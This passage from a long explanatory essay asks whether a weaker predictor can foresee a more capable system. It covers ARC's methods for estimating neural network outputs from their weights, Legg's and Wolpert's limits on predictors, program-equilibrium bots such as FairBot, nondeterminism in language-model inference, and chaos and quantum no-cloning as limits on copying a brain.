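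People can correct an estimate like this whenever they notice a connection. Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would take any set of heuristic arguments and revise its estimate correctly. They left open whether any such algorithm could accept the sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

### Competing with random sampling

The Alignment Research Center later adopted a goal that is easier to measure. Its researchers want to estimate a neural network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). They conjecture that this is always possible if the estimating algorithm also receives a suitable explanation of the network's structure, roughly no longer than the list of numbers that define the network. They don't expect people to understand these explanations, which may be as hard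 to read as the network itself.

These estimates differ from sampling in how they treat examples. Suppose an algorithm's only argument about a network gives an average output of 0, and the algorithm then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. The Center's researchers would have the algorithm count only those 100 inputs as 1s and keep the rest at 0, because nothing in the argument connects the tested inputs to the others. This seems to ignore strong evidence of a pattern, but the researchers reply that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation of why should exist, and the algorithm needs that explanation.

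They accept that some averages have no deeper explanation. For example, a network might take 100 bits but use only the first ten, and happen to output 1 for 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. An algorithm can use an explanation that only ten bits matter, but it still has to try the combinations to find the average. If it has time for just half of them, it will do only slightly better than random sampling.

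### Estimates from a network's weights

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and then, in a common design, replaces every negative sum with zero. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied networks before any training. MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are simple networks in which every number in one layer feeds into every sum in the next. The researchers wanted to estimate a particular network's average output over all random inputs from its weights, without running it on any.

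In their setting, each input number independently follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A weighted sum of these numbers also follows a bell curve, with a variance equal to the sum of the squared weights. If its standard deviation is σ, replacing the negative values with zero gives an average of σ/√(2π), about 0.4σ. The averages after the first layer can therefore be calculated directly from the weights. In later layers, the sums follow bell curves only approximately, and they depend on one another because they are computed from the same earlier numbers. Wu and colleagues correct for this by carrying cumulants from layer to layer. Including higher-order cumulants improves accuracy in wide networks but takes more computation. A full table of third-order cumulants for a layer of 256 numbers has almost 17 million entries, although one version of the method stores it more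 compactly.

They proved that, when the number of layers is fixed and the accuracy target is demanding enough, this version reaches the target faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, the count of numbers in each layer. The proof covers networks that use polynomials in place of the zeroing step, but the experiments used ordinary zeroing. To get reference answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs.

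The advantage shrank quickly as the researchers added layers. In networks 256 wide with two hidden layers (the layers before the final weighted sums), the best versions had about a thousandth of the mean squared error of sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations, so a typical error was about 30 times smaller. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also notes that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because the researchers made no serious attempt to optimise them.

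The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with four hidden layers, changing the last one to output 1 if a sum exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Their algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 sample runs. An event that happens once in 570,000 inputs will almost certainly not appear in that many samples, and for events rarer than about one in 5,695, sampling does worse on average than guessing zero. For events as rare as one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30% of the true probability. As with the 30 conditions, understanding how a rare event could happen makes it possible to estimate its probability without seeing it happen.

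The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that the methods break down in deeper networks and invites outsiders to improve them. Entrants may use sampling if they think it works better, and the prize pool is at least $100,000. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final round uses networks that are 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and closes on 17 October 2026.

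### Trained networks

This method suits networks with random weights because the most important connections between their numbers tend to be of low order. Training can make particular higher-order connections much more important, so an algorithm that stops at the third or fourth order may miss them. The researchers have therefore also tried to analyse very small trained networks individually.

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) describes networks that read a sequence of numbers and identify which is the second largest. The smallest network has only 10 weights and reads two numbers, so it has to pick the smaller one. It gives each position a score and chooses the higher. *AlgZoo* shows that the difference between the two scores follows a simple linear formula in each of six regions of possible inputs. The network is always right in four of these regions. In the other two, the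 formula gives the inputs almost equal weight, to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can err only when the inputs are nearly equal. The error rate calculated from these formulas is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate measured by running the network. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

Their next network has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. By exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights, they roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They couldn't do the same for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so they couldn't go through the regions one by one. They found that some parts of the network keep track of the largest number so far, or of the largest number with one position left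 out. They used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still couldn't derive the 95.3% from the trained network's weights. Hilton (2026), in the August talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, still described matching sampling on such models as "surprisingly difficult".

Researchers can learn more about trained networks if they allow themselves some runs. *Low probability estimation*, an earlier talk (Hilton, 2025), covered experiments on estimating rare outputs of language models with one to four layers. One approach runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Another extrapolates to the rare case from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. Both did better than plain sampling, and the first did better than the second, but both require running the model.

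Running the largest models is still the only practical way to find out what they will do. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that the only way he can find out how often OpenAI's language model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems is to give it the problems and count how many it solves. He thinks an explanation of its success rate very probably exists, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation in their own fields. He is less confident that anyone can find such explanations with a reasonable amount of work, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

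## Must a predictor be as complex as what it predicts?

A predictor that can't read a target's program can still watch the target's outputs and try to guess the next one. In the LessWrong thread about birds and car engines, Dagon asked how large a model would have to be to guess correctly. One measure of size is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program can print it. For the results of a million coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the full list. The choice of programming language changes the length by at most a fixed amount, since a program in one language can include a translator for another.

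In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), the computer scientist Shane Legg used this measure to work out how complex a predictor has to be. The targets are programs that output an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and the predictors are programs that take the symbols so far and guess the next one. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made its last one. Legg gave the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so only the length of their programs limits them.

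### Legg's results

Every sequence that a program can generate has a predictor of about the same complexity or less. Such a predictor can contain the shortest program that generates the sequence. When it receives the first n symbols, it counts them, runs that program until n + 1 symbols have come out, and outputs the last one. It never makes a mistake, and the only information it uses from its input is the number of symbols. The instructions for counting and running add the same small amount of code for every sequence. This is the argument about copying in mathematical form, since the predictor succeeds by running the target's own program.

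Some predictors are far simpler than the sequences they learn. Suppose a sequence starts with the results of a million coin tosses and continues with zeros forever. Any program that generates it has to contain roughly a million bits, but a predictor that always guesses 0 takes one line of code. It gets about half of the tosses wrong and makes no mistakes after that.

A slightly longer program can learn a sequence that repeats the same million tosses forever, by finding the shortest repeating pattern that fits the results so far. The program is short, but by the time it predicts reliably, it has acquired the sequence's complexity from the data by storing a million results in memory. A predictor with a simple program may therefore still need a large memory to meet sbenthall's condition that it be able to represent its target's structure.

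No predictor learns every sequence. For example, a predictor might guess whichever symbol has appeared more often so far, and guess 0 on a tie. The counts are tied before the sequence starts, so it guesses 0, and it is wrong if the first symbol is 1. Now 1 has appeared more often, so it guesses 1, and it is wrong if the second symbol is 0. The counts are then tied again, so the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on makes it wrong at every step.

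A child could continue that sequence. A second predictor, which starts with 0 and then always guesses the opposite of the last symbol, gets only its first symbol wrong. But on the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1, the second predictor gets every symbol wrong, while the first predictor is right from the second symbol onwards.

Legg's proof uses the diagonal construction to defeat any predictor. A program runs the predictor on the symbols so far, outputs the opposite of its guess, and repeats. This program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence it produces is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each symbol and output the less likely one. This keeps the predictor's success rate from rising significantly above one half.

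The main theorem follows from this. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The sequence it fails to learn must then have a complexity greater than n. But that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor's complexity must be at least n minus a fixed amount. If the extra instructions take 200 bits, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 bits needs a program of more than 9,800 bits.

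Legg also showed that the predictor need not be much longer than this. It can run all programs of up to n bits side by side and follow one whose output matches the symbols so far. But some of these programs stop producing output, and because of the halting problem the predictor can't always tell which ones. Legg solves this by writing into the predictor the number of programs that go on producing output forever. The predictor then waits until that many programs have each produced enough symbols. The number takes only slightly more than n bits to write and makes up nearly all of the predictor's length. No short program could calculate it, because the predictor would then be shorter than the theorem allows.

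For large n, nobody can prove that a particular program is a predictor of this kind. Suppose such a proof existed for n = 1,000,000. A short program could search all possible proofs in order until it found one like this, then output the predictor. That predictor would have low complexity, since a short program produces it, and this contradicts the theorem. Legg estimated that for reasonable systems of axioms, such proofs become impossible at around n = 1,000.

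### One target or a whole class

The theorem applies to a predictor that has to learn every sequence up to some level of complexity. Predicting a single target requires only a predictor for that target, which may be as simple as always guessing 0.

Some sequences do require complex predictors. Legg proved that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. He combined all the shorter predictors into one, which always copies the guess of whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each symbol of the sequence is the opposite of the combined predictor's guess, so at every step a predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another. Since there are only finitely many predictors, each of them makes infinitely many mistakes.

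However, generating such a sequence takes an enormous amount of computation. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor learns every sequence whose program, from some point on, reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2<sup>n</sup> steps. Any machine that does a limited amount of work between outputs meets this condition. After n symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2<sup>n+1</sup> steps, discards those whose output doesn't match the symbols so far, and uses the first remaining program, in a fixed order, to predict the next symbol. A target with a longer program therefore requires more data and more time, but not a longer predictor.

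The predictor is far too slow to use in practice. After 100 symbols, it has to run about 2<sup>101</sup> programs for 2<sup>101</sup> steps each, or about 6 × 10<sup>60</sup> steps in total. A computer that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 2 × 10<sup>35</sup> years. The predictor also can't try a program of a million bits until it has seen a million symbols.

### Complexity and capability

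The length of a program is a poor guide to its capability. A program a few pages long could play perfect chess by following every legal line of play to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the move with the best guaranteed result. But Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1950 that about 10<sup>120</sup> different games of ordinary length are possible. A computer that checked a billion billion games a second would need more than 10<sup>94</sup> years to check them all, so the program would take far too long to be usable.

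A long, complex program can also play chess badly. A beginner could beat one that looks up its moves in a table of a billion random entries. A chess program that beats every grandmaster takes up less than a gigabyte, and by Cannell's estimate the pattern of a human mind is more than 100,000 times as large. Even if most of what a brain stores is repetitive or irrelevant to chess, a person is probably more complex than the program and will almost certainly lose to it. Because a minimum complexity for predictors is not a minimum capability, Legg's theorem doesn't by itself prevent a less capable mind from predicting a more capable one.

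Legg remarked that the same proof works for complexity measures that account for time or memory, provided that reversing a single symbol adds little complexity. For time, computing each symbol of the sequence that defeats a predictor requires running the predictor once and reversing its guess. A predictor that learns every sequence whose symbols each take up to a million steps to compute must therefore sometimes take about a million steps to make a guess.

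This version is closer to the premise that a less capable mind can't run a more capable one, because it compares amounts of computing. But it still concerns a whole class of targets, and some of them are easy to predict. The class includes a program that does a million steps of pointless work before each symbol and always outputs 0, which the one-line predictor can easily predict. Legg also saw that limiting only the target's time doesn't make the problem realistic, because his short predictor that tries every program can learn all such targets if its own time is unlimited. He thought one would have to limit both the target's time and the predictor's, and also ask how quickly the predictor learns, which makes the mathematics much harder.

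### Wolpert's physical version

Legg's predictors are ordinary computer programs, but more exotic machines have limits too. David Wolpert (2000), in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part I*, proved that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before it happens, even when given a description of the system. The proof doesn't rely on chaos, quantum mechanics or infinite systems. It covers infinitely fast computers, computers more powerful than a Turing machine, and computers that include human beings.

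A simplified version of the argument uses two computers, A and B, which will each display "yes" or "no" at noon. In the morning, someone asks A whether B will display "yes", and asks B whether A will display "no". A is right only if both computers display the same word, and B is right only if they display different words, so they can't both be right, however fast they are. Wolpert compared his proof to the paradox of the Cretan who says that all Cretans are liars.

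It follows that two computers can't both be infallible predictors of everything outside themselves. Wolpert's result therefore applies to any computer unless it is so powerful that no second one like it can exist anywhere in the universe. But A could be right about B every time, as long as B is sometimes wrong about A. The argument also doesn't favor the more capable machine, so B might be the one that is wrong even if B is a supercomputer and A is a pocket calculator.

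The result also doesn't show that mistakes are common. In the example, the questions guarantee a mistake only because each computer's correct answer depends on the other's answer. Questions about the weather or the strength of a bridge don't create this loop. Wolpert's proof also rules out a computer that can infallibly work out the past, which suggests that the difficulty comes more from self-reference than from predicting the future.

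### People who try not to be predicted

People can create the same kind of loop deliberately. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, the philosopher Michael Scriven (1965) argued that some human choices cannot be predicted, however much the predictor knows. He began with predictions that defeat themselves. For example, an insurer who turns down a driver with a bad record reveals that it expects another accident, and the driver may then take more care. Scriven argued that people can defeat a prediction even if nobody reveals it, because someone who knows what the predictor knows can work out the prediction and then do something else.

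His argument is about a rational person who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. She knows all the information the predictor is using and has time to work out what it implies before she chooses. If it implies that she will turn left, she works this out and turns right, so some of the information must have been false. If all the information is true, then it can't imply which way she will turn.

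The predictor can't solve this by allowing for her contrariness and reversing the prediction, because she can work out the final prediction after any number of reversals. A third person could watch them both and predict that she will do the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven answered that she can defeat this observer too if she knows what the observer knows and has enough options. With n options, she can falsify up to n − 1 different predictions. He accepted that some vaguer predictions would still be safe, such as that she will pick one of the available options.

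Scriven thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way, so the argument doesn't depend on anything special about people. He also didn't think the argument disproved determinism, because something causes the person's choice and an observer might be able to explain it fully afterwards.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson found a hidden premise in this argument. They called the two people the predictor and the avoider. Scriven's argument requires that both be able to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, which includes working through the avoider's calculations, and the avoider has to duplicate the predictor's calculations. Suppose each must go through all of the other's steps and then take one more. If the avoider takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs 1,001, but then the avoider needs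 1,002, and so on, so they can't both finish.

One of them must therefore run out of time. If the avoider runs out, she must choose without knowing the prediction, and the predictor is right. If the predictor runs out, he can only guess. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could ever finish, and they took Scriven's strange conclusion as a good reason to think this was impossible.

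Lewis and Richardson granted that for any predictor there could be an avoider whom that predictor can't predict. But for any avoider there could also be a predictor with enough time to succeed. Scriven needed the stronger claim that there could be a single avoider whom no possible predictor could predict. Legg's results have the same form, since every predictor fails on some sequence but every computable sequence has a predictor that never fails.

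Lewis and Richardson also considered an avoider with no limit, who puts off choosing until she has finished calculating. No predictor with finite time could predict her. But if an avoider can be unlimited, so can a predictor, and then neither would ever stop calculating. Lewis and Richardson denied that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

Their reply works against Scriven's claim about unpredictability in principle, but it doesn't help a weaker predictor. An avoider that has more computing power than the predictor, and knows what the predictor knows, can prevent exact prediction. This is probably the best case for the claim that lesser minds can't predict greater ones. But the target must want to avoid prediction, and doing so can require worse choices. A chess program that never played a move its opponent expected would have to give up the best move whenever it was obvious.

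### Programs that predict each other

Sometimes both sides benefit from being predictable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

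*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other's text before choosing. The simplest way to get cooperation is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It can recognize a copy by comparing the two texts, without running its opponent. But *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, explains that the texts must match byte for byte. An extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other.

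A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy what the opponent does. This fails when two such programs meet, because the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end. As with Lewis and Richardson's predictor and avoider, neither can finish simulating all the other's steps, even though each would cooperate if the other did.

Barasz and colleagues avoid the regress by using proofs. Their program FairBot looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, unless the axioms lead to false conclusions.

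When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent with their instructions. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that they cooperate. Under the theorem, if the axioms prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then they also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate, making the statement true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this, so by Löb's theorem they also prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it needs to cooperate.

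A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) covers FairBots that stop after a fixed amount of searching. Two such FairBots both defect if the limit is too low for them to complete any proof, but they both cooperate once it is high enough.

Each FairBot predicts the other's exact output without simulating it. The two don't have to be copies, and neither has to be more complex than the other. They can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms. The main limitation is that FairBot must be able to prove the opponent's behaviour from its text. FairBot treats a program that would cooperate, but for reasons too complicated to prove, the same as one that defects.

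FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get $3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do better. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It therefore cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against a program that always cooperates.

Caspar Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, kept simulation but ensured that it ends. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last one cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate. Oesterheld compared the program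 to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move.

The drawback is that an opponent that always defects can take advantage of Oesterheld's program 5% of the time. This opponent would still earn only $1.10 on average, compared with $2 for submitting Oesterheld's program. The method also has trouble with more than two players. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that a program which simulates two others starts more simulations than it ends. With a 5% chance of stopping, each simulation leads to 1.9 new ones on average, so there would be about 600 at the tenth level and more after that. They designed programs that can sustain a much wider range of agreements, especially if all the programs can see the same random numbers.

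### When the target can simulate the predictor

A weaker predictor can sometimes predict a target that is powerful enough to simulate it. Decision theorists study an example called "agent simulates predictor", which Gary Drescher proposed as a variation on Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take either a closed box alone or that box and an open one containing $1,000. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

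In Drescher's version, the agent can simulate the predictor in full, while the predictor has only a general understanding of how the agent makes decisions. The agent runs the simulation to learn whether the closed box contains the money. Either way, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the closed one empty. The agent gets $1,000, whereas a less powerful agent that could be relied on to take only the closed box would have gotten $1,000,000.

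Vladimir Slepnev gave a mathematical version in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent but stronger axioms. The agent can search through very long proofs but uses only the axioms of arithmetic. The predictor can search only through much shorter proofs, but it uses the axioms of set theory, from which it can prove that the agent's axioms are reliable. It can therefore establish what the agent will do without repeating the agent's long search.

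*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes another of Slepnev's examples. A human plays a game against an agent that can simulate the human completely. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a very powerful predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

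The human was able to predict the exact output of a much more capable agent because only one reply to a 9 earns the agent anything. The agent's ability to predict the human also makes the agent easier to predict. An agent that couldn't foresee the 9 might well have written 5, leaving both players with nothing.

Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could harm an agent in this way, and took the example as a sign that the agent's decision method was flawed. A different agent might always write 5, even when it foresaw a 9. A human who wrote 9, expecting this agent to give way, would get nothing, while one who understood its policy would write 5 and earn $5. With either agent, the human needs to know how it responds to what it foresees, but doesn't need to reproduce its calculations.

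## Would an identical copy give the right answer?

A predictor who needs the exact output and finds no shortcut can still try to run a copy of the target. Even with the same program, internal state and input, the copy may produce a different output. If the program uses random numbers, the copy must use the same ones. It must also do its arithmetic in the same way, including the rounding.

Random numbers are usually easy to match. Most programs calculate them by a formula from a starting number called a seed, so two machines running the same program with the same seed produce the same sequence. Some programs instead read a physical source of noise, so nobody can give the copy the right numbers until the target has read them. Rounding is easier to overlook, but it also matters, for example in AI language models.

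### Eighty answers to one prompt

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but people who repeat a prompt at this setting still often get different answers.

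Computers do most calculations with fractions using floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real machines keep more digits, but a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time and uses the results in further sums, so the order of addition can slightly change the scores.

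The order changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server's output is fixed once all the requests in the batch are fixed, but each user knows only their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the changing order to batching (LLM inference means running a large language model). It argues that people are mostly wrong when they blame graphics chips, as they often do, because the chips' many processors may finish their work in a different order each time. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on one of these chips gives the same result every time, down to the last bit.

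The lab's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The two options had nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in the scores could switch the model's choice, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

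The researchers then rewrote the routines that do the sums so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two fixed versions.

### Chips, caches and dates

A fixed order on one machine doesn't guarantee the same order on another. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one model, the score on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. In one example, two runs matched until the model had to choose between "know" and "have". One run favoured "know" by 49.75% to 43.91%, while the other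 favoured "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%. Using 32 bits for each number instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, went further and fixed the order of the sums that make up most of a model's computation, so that those sums matched exactly on three generations of chip. While testing, they also found that one model's software inserted the current date into every prompt, so runs that went past midnight received a different input. This alone made the answers to as many as 37.6% of prompts diverge, and it looked just like a hardware fault.

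The internal state can also differ without anyone noticing. To save time, servers often store intermediate results for the opening part of a prompt in a cache and reuse them when another prompt starts the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested the effect of this reuse, sending requests one at a time so that batching couldn't interfere. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse on, a model using 16-bit weights departed from its uncached behaviour in 37.4% of multi-step tasks, and a version compressed to four bits did so in 82.5%. When the researchers restored the cache to the same state before each run, the cached runs matched one another exactly. The outputs had therefore depended on the server's history, which isn't part of the user's request and isn't visible to the user.

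Makers of server software now offer settings meant to remove such differences, but these don't yet work everywhere. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two widely used systems in these modes, comparing the scores bit by bit while varying batch size, caching and how the software split up the prompt. One model passed most of the tests, but another had some mismatches in every setup they tried. Their own system, designed to be provably consistent, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token, so comparing them bit by bit is a stricter test than most users need.

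An exact copy of a language model is therefore possible, but someone who has the model's weights may still get the wrong answer if they don't know the chip, the cache or the other requests on the server. Engineers can control all three if they run the server themselves and accept some loss of speed.

### When small errors double

Digital copying works because a computer's state is a finite list of 0s and 1s, which another machine can read without error. Physical systems have no such list, and every measurement of them has limited precision. The resulting errors hardly matter in systems where they stay small, but in chaotic systems they grow exponentially.

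One simple chaotic system starts with a number between 0 and 1. At each step, it doubles the number and drops any whole part, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part removes the digit that crosses the point. Someone who has measured only the first 20 binary digits, an accuracy of about one in a million, therefore knows nothing about where the number is after 20 steps. Measuring ten more digits makes the measurement about a thousand times more accurate but extends the prediction by only ten steps. In general, if the error starts at ε and doubles at every step, it reaches the size of the whole range after log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) steps.

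This system has a shortcut, since the number after t steps is 2<sup>t</sup> times the starting number with the whole-number part dropped. A system can therefore be chaotic without being computationally irreducible. A predictor can know the rule and apply it quickly but still fail because nobody can measure the starting number precisely enough.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts argue that chaos limits how well anyone can predict a human brain. They point out that a predictor with unlimited computing power would still have to obey the laws of physics, so it couldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from heat and quantum effects at the scale of atoms. If the brain amplifies that uncertainty exponentially, extra intelligence stops helping once the errors are large enough to affect behaviour. Heninger and Johnson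 compare this to the weather, where simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days.

AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) collects the evidence. In connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In recordings of human brains during epileptic seizures, it doubled every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement in measurement would extend a prediction by at most a tenth of a second for the neurons and by 3 to 5 seconds for the seizure. The retina responds in the same way to each flash of a slowly flashing light, but its response becomes chaotic above about 15 flashes a second. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal whole-brain activity show chaos or noise.

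The argument depends on whether disturbances can grow from atoms to behaviour. In a computer they can't, because a slight change in voltage still leaves a 1 as a 1. If the brain had a similar level at which small disturbances died out, a predictor could ignore everything below it. *Chaos in Humans* concludes that the brain has no such level and that nobody could predict a brain completely. Its evidence is weaker than that conclusion, because it also reports orderly behaviour at every scale and concedes that it is hard to demonstrate disturbances growing through every level. But predicting every detail would require disturbances to die out everywhere in the brain, so the conclusion is probably right for exact prediction over more than a short time.

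Much less follows for other kinds of prediction. A driver may reliably stop at red lights for decades, even if nobody could predict exactly when her foot will move. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable, but warn that the statistics of more complicated ones may also change unpredictably. RIKEN's *Chaotic dynamics in the brain may enable probabilistic thinking* (2024) describes a computational analysis in which two neuroscientists suggest that chaos helps the brain calculate probabilities.

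Yudkowsky (2016), in *Faithful simulation*, also expected chaos to rule out a perfect simulation of a brain, and asked what an adequate one would be. He wanted a simulation almost as useful as the original for whatever purpose people had in mind. Small random errors might be harmless, but small errors in the same direction, such as every simulated synapse releasing slightly too much serotonin, might make the simulated person behave very differently. Paul Christiano suggested in reply that a judge as capable as the simulator should find it hard to tell the simulation from the original by its behaviour. A simulation could meet this sensible standard for a substitute and still predict the person's choices wrongly, for example by ordering tea on a day when the real person orders coffee.

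### Does quantum mechanics forbid the copy?

Better instruments might one day measure a brain in far more detail. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explored the possibility that the laws of physics limit that detail. He relied on the no-cloning theorem, under which no process can take a system in an unknown quantum state and produce two systems in that state.

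The proof is short. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β determine the chances of finding 0 or 1 when someone measures it. A copying machine would have to turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would turn the combination into

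α|00⟩ + β|11⟩.

But two real copies would be in the state

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α<sup>2</sup>|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β<sup>2</sup>|11⟩.

These are the same only if α or β is zero, so the machine fails on every state that combines 0 and 1. Measuring the qubit first doesn't help, because the measurement gives a single 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information. Quantum teleportation can recreate an unknown state somewhere else, but it destroys the original, so a predictor who used it on a person would have a copy but no longer have the person whose behavior the copy was meant to predict.

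Aaronson suggested that chaos might amplify the states of some qubits until they affected whether a neuron fired, perhaps through the channels that let sodium into the cell. Ordinary quantum randomness would then be enough to prevent exact prediction, but Aaronson wanted behaviour to which nobody could even assign reliable probabilities. That requires qubits whose states trace back to the beginning of the universe without passing through any large object that someone could have measured. Light from a laser doesn't qualify, because a predictor could examine the laser. He considered the faint radiation left over from the early universe, but it dates only from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and a person deep in a mine would be shielded from it. He didn't know whether suitable qubits exist, and was sceptical of the whole picture. He claimed only that it was coherent and that evidence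 could refute it.

But a brain may not depend on such fine detail. Aaronson himself thought there was overwhelming evidence that the brain computes and stores information in ordinary, non-quantum ways at the scale neuroscientists mostly study. The no-cloning theorem doesn't rule out copying that kind of information. If a person's memories and habits consist of the connections between brain cells, a scanner could in principle record them without recording the quantum states. Aaronson's proposal works only if quantum events sometimes change what a person decides. Nobody knows whether this happens, or how often.

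A copy of the connections might also pass for a person without predicting what a particular person would do. Aaronson distinguished simulating a specific brain from simulating something brain-like that could hold a convincing conversation. None of the limits from chaos and quantum mechanics rules out the second.

### The limits of a perfect copy

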